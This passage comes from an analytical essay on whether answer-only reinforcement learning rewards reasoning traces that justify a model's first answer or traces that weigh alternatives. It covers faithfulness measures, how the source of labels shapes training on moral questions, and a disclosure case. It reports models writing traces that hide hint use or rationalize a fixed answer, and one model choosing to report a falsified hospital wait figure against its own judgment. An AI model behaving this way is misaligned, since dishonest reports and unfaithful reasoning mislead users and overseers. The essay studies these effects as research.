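The DeepSeek comparison is more credible, but it tests the effect of training on another model's traces. DeepSeek made the distilled models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on traces from R1, which had itself gone through reinforcement learning. The distilled models' dependence on the trace fits the earlier finding that a model can learn a usable way of reasoning from examples. The other labels are also doubtful. Basu and Chakraborty list Nemotron-Ultra among the models without reinforcement learning, yet it scored 89% on mathematics. They classified Grok-4's reasoning mode by its behavior because xAI has not disclosed how it trained the model, so Grok-4 can't count as separate support for the rule.

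A smaller experiment in the same paper is more relevant to how models weigh conflicting considerations. Basu and Chakraborty wrote 100 short reviews with a single clear cue and 100 with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting in a beautiful story. Deleting a sentence of reasoning changed Claude Opus's answer 3% of the time on the clear reviews and 35% on the conflicting ones. The rate rose from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 18% to 30% for GPT-OSS-120B. All three models' answers thus depended more on their reasoning when the considerations conflicted, as they do in the sister's case. The experiment compares finished models, so it doesn't show how training affected this dependence.

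### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the measures. Jia and colleagues compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89% of cases and a distilled DeepSeek model in 54%. But cutting off the answer's access to the trace changed Qwen3-8B's answers less than the DeepSeek model's, so by that measure Qwen3-8B depended less on its trace. Deleting single sentences can also mislead, because an answer may depend heavily on the trace without depending on any one sentence. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of Basu and Chakraborty's school mathematics problems without a trace and 96% with one, yet deleting a sentence changed its answer about 1% of the time.

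None of the measures corresponds to the distinction between justifying an answer and weighing alternatives. Scoring a polished, accurate, one-sided defense of a first answer on each measure would show this.

| Measure | What earns a good score | Would a polished one-sided trace earn it? |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's 1 to 5 scale | Argument that doesn't strain towards a fixed conclusion | Only if the judge misses the slant |
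| Causal importance | The answer's probability moves as the trace unfolds | No |
| Sufficiency | An outsider reaches the same answer from the trace alone | Yes |
| Agreement of trace and answer | The trace's conclusion matches the answer | Yes |
| Supported steps | Each step draws on the right documents | Yes |
| Response to planted reasoning | An opposing argument changes the conclusion, and the model stays coherent | Only if the model yields |
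| Necessity of steps | Deleting a sentence changes the answer | Seldom |
| Mention of the hint | The trace reveals the hint | Only with a hint, and if the trace mentions it |

The tasks also differ. Dependence on the trace grew where the model needed it, as on the puzzles with gains above 50 points. It fell or stayed flat where an easier route existed, such as using a professor's guess or a visible set of tests. In the disagreement over the loan experiment, these results mostly favor those who said that the outcome depends on whether the task needs the trace.

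Differences in starting point explain some of the rest, but they leave a contradiction. Training on example traces before reinforcement learning raised the causal importance of the reasoning on the grid puzzles, but in the MiMo family the version fine-tuned first was less faithful. A model that has learned to work through a problem may also be able to recover from a planted error, often without mentioning it, so that it depends more on its own reasoning and less on reasoning that someone has inserted. None of these studies applied both tests to the same model, which would show whether this explanation is right.

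Anthropic tested its model throughout training and saw a gain followed by a plateau. Comparing only the first and last versions can miss such a rise or a later fall.

### Faithfulness before training

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied what can be predicted from the traces a model writes before reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on as few as eight problems. They also tried corrupted answer labels and rewards that used no correct answers, such as agreement with the majority of the model's own samples. They counted a trace as faithful if another language model judged that it was logically consistent with the answer and contained the information needed to justify it.

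Trained on eight mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B took 170 updates to come within 1% of its highest training reward, and by then it had gained 32 points on a separate test of 500 problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached that point in 55 updates and gained 11 points. Llama's responses were more varied, but far fewer of its correct answers came with a trace that supported them. Llama also fitted wrong labels almost as readily as right ones. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama was memorizing answers and that low faithfulness, more than low variety, distinguishes models that fail to generalize.

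The two-type model gives one reason memorizing would matter. Once a model has memorized the answers to its eight problems, its groups are unanimous and it learns nothing more from the reward. A model that starts with reasoning that supports its answers makes informative mistakes for longer.

To test the causal claim, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of the base Llama-3.2-3B model on 43,500 mathematics problems, one on full reasoning traces and the other on final solutions. Only the copy trained on full traces improved substantially when it then learned from eight problems or from a majority-vote reward. The gains were much larger when the researchers first continued the model's pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. These interventions also raised the share of supporting traces.

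The prediction works less well outside mathematics. On science questions, nearly all models wrote traces that supported their answers, so the share of such traces did not separate good learners from bad ones. The researchers had to combine that share with the number of different supporting traces each model produced. A trace can also support an answer without having tested it. The study adds to the selection argument that the traces a model writes before reinforcement learning help determine whether answer-only rewards build on its reasoning or bypass it.

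### The missing count

None of these experiments counts justifying and weighing traces during training on questions where the model's leaning is known in advance. The hinted arithmetic problems had a planted leaning of known reliability, but Jia and colleagues recorded only whether traces mentioned the hint, not whether they tested it. Computing CIR requires the probability of the answer at every point in the trace, starting near the leaning itself, but CIR averages those probabilities into a single number. The closest in aim is Gai, Zeng and colleagues' distinction between early and gradual confidence.

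Before training, researchers would record the model's answer to each question without a trace and sort the questions by whether that answer earns the reward. At several points during training, they would sample many traces per question and note how often the final answer differs from the recorded one, and in which direction. This would give q, the overturn rate, and the correction rate at each stage, along with the share of traces that had no chance of changing the first answer.

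## Where the reward comes from when the question is moral

To count a change of answer as an overturn or a correction, someone has to know which answer is right. A program can check a sum, but for the question about the sister, trainers must get the label (the answer that earns the reward) from somewhere else. They might use majority opinion, a written policy, a reward model (a model trained to predict human ratings) or the model itself. Trainers who choose different sources can push the same model in opposite directions.

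For questions with two possible answers, a rearranged form of the reward gap shows why. Let c be the share of questions on which weighing changes the model's answer, and f the share of those changes that end on the label. Each change either gains a reward or loses one, so:

Δ = c(1 − 2f)

A positive gap means that justifying traces get more reward than weighing traces. Weighing gets more only if over half of the verdicts it changes end on the label. Reversing every label flips the sign of the gap but keeps its size, which can't exceed c, the share of verdicts that weighing changes. In Madur's comparison, reasoning changed between 1% and 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. On those scenarios, no choice of labels could have produced a gap above 0.01 for the models whose verdicts changed least often, or above 0.09 for those whose verdicts changed most often.

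### What each kind of label rewards

Labels from majority opinion tend to make q high, because a model trained on what people write already leans towards common verdicts. Gemma 2 9B matched the labels on nearly 90% of the short Social Chemistry items without a reasoning trace. A weighing trace that reaches an unusual verdict counts as an overturn, however good its reasons. Weighing can increase the reward only on the few questions where the model's initial leaning differs from common opinion, and only by moving the answer back to that opinion.

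The answer format matters too. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had three large models rate Social Chemistry situations on a five-point scale after four steps of reasoning. The ratings matched the labels only 50 to 57% of the time. Weighing the considerations could therefore correct many more answers in this format, although a rating one point off is hardly a moral mistake.

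A written policy fixes the label by rule, for example "never disclose genetic results without the patient's consent". If the model leans towards "tell" in every such case, q is 0 and any trace that changes the answer raises the reward. This favors weighing only for a while, because the model can also earn full reward by adopting "do not tell" as its new leaning, much as Howe and Carroll's models adopted the side their reward favored. After that, q is 1 and weighing can only lower the reward.

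*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) shows with counts how much the label matters. The study includes 264 scenarios in which following a written approval rule lets a loss fall on someone absent, much as confidentiality lets one fall on the sister. The model can follow the rule, break it openly to prevent the loss, or contact the person who could approve an exception, which keeps the rule but comes too late to prevent the loss. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B chose once without reasoning and once after reasoning, and 258 scenarios gave a readable choice both times. Reasoning changed the choice in 134 of them, mostly away from breaking the rule. The model broke the rule in 140 scenarios without reasoning and in 65 after reasoning.

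If the choice without reasoning stands for the leaning, and every reasoned choice for the result of weighing, the counts give q, a and b under two possible labels:

| Answer that earns the reward | q | a | b | Weighing earns | Gap Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.33 | −0.22 |
| Break the rule and prevent the loss | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.25 | +0.29 |

The same traces receive more reward than the choice without reasoning under one label and much less under the other. The figures are rough, because on the study's main scenarios that choice matched the model's freely sampled answer only 69 to 77% of the time, so some of the changes are noise.

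Reward models learn the tendencies of the people who rated their training examples. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), a study of automated driving, reports that raters favored actions that looked heroic over actions with better outcomes. The reward model's scores levelled off while the outcomes kept getting worse. If a language model shares the raters' intuitions, a reward model trained on their ratings makes q high, just as majority opinion does.

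Random errors in a reward model do less harm. On two-answer questions, a judge that is wrong at random with probability ε multiplies the gap by 1 − 2ε, because each wrong label reverses a gain or a loss. In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small judge of moral reasoning that agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time on practical dilemmas and 69% on questions about ethical theories. A judge of verdicts with random errors at those rates would preserve 74% of the gap on the dilemmas and 38% on the theory questions.

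When the model supplies its own label, the incentive to weigh depends on how the label is produced. The majority vote of its own samples will usually match its leaning, so q is close to 1 and weighing can add almost nothing to the reward. A label taken from the model's considered judgment can instead reward weighing. When GPT-OSS-20B judged Reblitz-Richardson's scenarios as an outside observer, after reasoning, it favored the reasoned choice over the unreasoned one in 25 of 31 decisive cases.

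### The sister's case under two labels

In an invented example, the trainers write 1,000 versions of the sister's case with different facts. In 700 of them, screening works and the sister has no other way to learn of her risk. In the other 300, the doctor's disclosure would achieve little because no treatment exists or the patient has agreed to tell her sister herself. The model leans towards "tell" in all 1,000. When it weighs the facts, it changes to "do not tell" in 240 of those 300 and, by mistake, in 35 of the 700.

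The trainers could take the labels from a survey of the public. Suppose most respondents think a sister ought to know, so the majority chooses "do not tell" in only 50 versions, all among the 300, and weighing reaches that answer in 40 of those 50. The trainers could instead ask a panel of clinical ethicists to read every version. Suppose the panel chooses "do not tell" in all 300.

| | Survey labels | Panel labels |
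|---|---|---|
| Leaning matches the label (q) | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Overturn rate (a) | 0.247 | 0.05 |
| Correction rate (b) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Justifying traces earn | 0.950 | 0.700 |
| Weighing traces earn | 0.755 | 0.905 |
| Gap Δ | +0.195 | −0.205 |

Weighing makes the same 275 changes of answer whether the reward comes from the survey or the panel, but the survey rewards 40 of them and the panel rewards 240. Under the replicator equation, justification would grow from 50% to 90% of traces in about 11 time units with the survey's rewards, and weighing would grow by the same amount in about the same time with the panel's.

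Using experts doesn't guarantee this result. If the ethicists applied a professional rule that the model had already absorbed, q would be high again. The original case also can't teach this model to weigh considerations, because the survey and the panel both choose "tell", which the model already leans toward. Only neighboring cases with different facts give the model a reason to check the facts.

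### What training on moral questions has done

An and Du (2026) used a nearly answer-only reward in *MoralReason*. Their dilemmas were ones on which human annotators had disagreed, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned about each dilemma as a utilitarian (who aims for the best outcome), a deontologist (who follows duties) or a virtue ethicist (who asks what a good person would do), and the action it chose became the label. An and Du trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B for each framework on 119 dilemmas, using GRPO with groups of four, and tested each copy on 50 others with a prompt that named no framework.

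The matching action earned 3 points, the other action −1, and an unclear decision −3. The reward was not strictly answer-only, because a trace also earned 0.3 points for each word it used from a list associated with the framework, up to 2 points. An and Du argue that the cap stops vocabulary from outweighing a wrong choice, and the arithmetic supports this, since a wrong choice earns at most 1 point and a right one at least 3. But when all four responses in a group choose the same action, their rewards differ only by vocabulary. Because GRPO rescales each group's advantages, even a small difference in vocabulary produces a full-sized update. In those groups, traces were rewarded for using utilitarian vocabulary, for example, whether or not they tested anything.

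An and Du measured how well the choices fitted each framework, relative to the other two, on a scale from 0 to 1. The utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964. The deontological score rose from 0.207 to 0.657 halfway through training and then declined. The virtue-ethics score started at 0.586 and never improved, which An and Du attribute to the model's existing bias towards that framework. The scale exaggerates differences, so 0.964 does not mean that 96% of choices were utilitarian. An and Du also report the best score reached on the test dilemmas during training. The experiment shows that rewarding verdicts can shift a model's choices on new dilemmas, but it does not measure whether the traces became more or less able to change those choices.

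Zhang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning itself, so their reward was not answer-only. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on MoReBench, for which experts wrote detailed criteria for each dilemma, such as which trade-offs a good response should consider. The small judge scored each response against these criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of desirable criteria the response met minus the weighted share of undesirable ones. GRPO raised Qwen's score on practical dilemmas from 0.37 to 0.54, and DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raised it to 0.67.

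The researchers then mapped 500 high-scoring responses per question by meaning. Responses to mathematics problems fell into several clusters, while responses to moral dilemmas gathered in one. In one dilemma, a brand offered a fashion blogger career opportunities for praising a poor dress. Six responses from three training methods all described the situation, listed the pros and cons of both options, and recommended an honest but constructive review along with a private message to the brand.

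These responses appear to weigh competing considerations but always reach the same recommendation, as one would expect after training with a grader that rewards balance. The model may be justifying an answer it had already chosen in a balanced format, or the question may have one plainly sensible answer. Because the reward scored the content of the reasoning, the experiment can't show what an answer-only reward would have done.

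De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, used the model as its own judge. They took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic solver to confirm that no action could satisfy both duties as encoded. Gemma-4 4B wrote eight responses to each dilemma, arguing from an assigned ethical framework. The same model then compared every pair of arguments twice, once in each order, and a preference that changed with the order counted as a tie. The reward therefore scored the quality of the argument rather than checking a verdict against a label, so it was not answer-only. In the main run, the researchers also gave credit only to the tokens of the visible answer, so the update did not act directly on the reasoning trace.

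The model became, in the words of the paper's subtitle, "decisive but pliable":

| Measure on new questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is hedged or indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with the narrator, whichever party is narrating | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
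| Model picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The answers used "must" and "should" more often, and "because", "though" and "even if" less often. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for verdicts learns to reach one, and that "the cheapest premise for a verdict is the one in the prompt." In a second run, they also applied the update to the trace. The traces grew by 47%, and the model accepted the user's framing 5.8 points more often than in the main run, although it recovered part of the lost accuracy on fables. They ran each version once, on one small model.

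This experiment supports only a limited inference for the selection argument. Training can make moral verdicts more consistent without making them better, so greater consistency is not evidence that a model is weighing considerations more. The experiment did not test whether rewarding only the verdict has the same effect.

### How firm moral leanings are

Premise 3 requires the model to favor one answer before it reasons. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested verdicts on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models gave a verdict first and then an explanation, so the verdict is close to the model's initial leaning. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96.1% of posts, and DeepSeek V3 on 86.6%. Small edits to irrelevant details changed 7.5% of verdicts, no more than asking again did.

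Retelling the same story from another point of view changed 24.3% of the verdicts. Across all the edits, 54.0% of verdicts that nobody was at fault changed, compared with 8.9% of verdicts that blamed the other party.

This is less of a problem for premise 3 than it seems, because the premise concerns one prompt at a time and the verdicts were mostly stable for a fixed wording. A model can lean firmly one way when the narrator tells the story and firmly the other way when a stranger tells it. The result matters more for q. If both tellings have the same label, the model's leaning must be wrong in at least one of them, and weighing could correct that error.

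When the models wrote the explanation before the verdict instead of after it, 22.8% of their verdicts on 100 unedited posts changed. Some of that is noise, and the sample deliberately included as many contested cases as clear ones, but these models' verdicts did depend on whether they had to explain first.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also had a language model label almost 10,000 traces from three reasoning models. In 58.3% of them, the reasoning model took a side in the first third of its analysis, before it had properly considered both parties. Checking that could plausibly have changed the verdict appeared in 28.4% of all traces, with shares of 50.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 21.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and 14.0% for QwQ-32B. The paper puts the share of traces with any checking at 45.8% in the main text but 85.6% in an appendix, so the amount of superficial checking is unclear.

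The 28.4% figure comes closest to a published share of traces that weigh moral questions. But it is based on how a trace reads, not whether the verdict changed, and the labels agreed only moderately with human raters on whether checking was serious. The two can differ, as with QwQ-32B, which often wrote "but wait" and had the least stable verdicts of the four reasoning models tested, though few of its checks were serious.

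Movement between ethical theories is equally ambiguous. Huang and colleagues had a language model identify the dominant framework at each of four prompted steps of reasoning. The framework changed in 55.4 to 57.7% of transitions between consecutive steps, and only 16.4 to 17.8% of traces kept one throughout. In their introduction, they describe a hypothetical model that considers a doctor's duty of confidentiality, then character, then costs and benefits, and concludes that disclosure is justified. The model might be weighing these considerations, or it might be collecting arguments for disclosure from every theory that supports it. The prompt asked for several perspectives at the third step, which probably produced some of the switching.

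Reblitz-Richardson's main experiment compared a model's actions with its judgments about what is right. In one scenario, a hospital earns a bonus if its average emergency wait is under 30 minutes, and the true figure is 38. OLMo-3-7B judged that the employee, Dana, should enter the true figure. Placed in Dana's position and told to reply with a single letter, it chose to enter 29 in 20 of 32 attempts. It acted against its own judgment in about one in five of the scenarios where its actions were most open to pressure.

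Asking the model to think about the stakes before acting brought its choice closer to its own judgment. Compared with an equally long task of restating the situation, thinking lowered the probability of the wrong action by 7.7 percentage points in OLMo-3 and 35 points in Llama-3.1-8B, so length alone doesn't explain the effect. About a third of the effect in OLMo-3 came from naming the norm at stake, so part of the change came from a reminder rather than from reasoning. Each model was tested on scenarios it had found tempting, so the effect on ordinary questions could be smaller.

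A model's choice without thinking can therefore differ from its considered view, and reasoning in a trace can correct it. How often this happens varies by model. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) tested how seven model families allocate healthcare between patients. With thinking, the rate at which DeepSeek-v4-Pro chose one patient fell from 32.8% to 1.7%. For five families, the rate was at or below 5% with or without thinking.

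### Whether contested questions favor weighing

A critic of the selection argument can build a strong case from these results. Models' leanings are least certain on contested moral questions, and a model loses little by reconsidering an uncertain leaning. Models also seem to check more where it is needed. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's data, different models agreed on 24.6% of the scenarios with the most checking and on 81.7% of those with the least. Reasoning can also raise agreement with human labels, which mostly reflect everyday judgment. Huang and colleagues found that six models matched the labels on 60.8% of moral questions when they reasoned in steps and could draw on any framework, against 53.8% when they answered in free form.

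Weighing a moral question increases a model's reward only if the label favors the resulting answer, and an uncertain question often has an uncertain label. Suppose 55% of the public would say "tell" about some version of the sister's case, and the label is the opinion of one person chosen at random. A model that weighs the case and changes from "tell" to "do not tell" loses 0.10 of a reward on average. If 95% of the public would say "tell", the same change loses 0.90. A model therefore risks less reward by reconsidering a contested question, but disagreement alone doesn't give it more reward for reconsidering. Using the majority vote of five people as the label hardly helps, because the vote would be "tell" only 59% of the time and would still depend on who was asked.

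A model earns more reward by weighing the considerations when the people who set the labels have thought hard about the case, mostly agree with each other, and often disagree with the model's leaning. The panel of ethicists was constructed to meet all of these conditions, but real experts may split on the hardest versions of the case as evenly as the public does.

When labels are close to random, other pressures determine which kind of reasoning training favors. If weighing changed a fifth of the answers on questions where 55% of labels support the model's leaning, each time away from that leaning, it would lower the average reward by 0.02. The earlier length penalty reduced the reward for a right answer after a weighing trace by the same amount. On such questions, a small length penalty or a habit carried over from mathematics could matter as much as the moral label.
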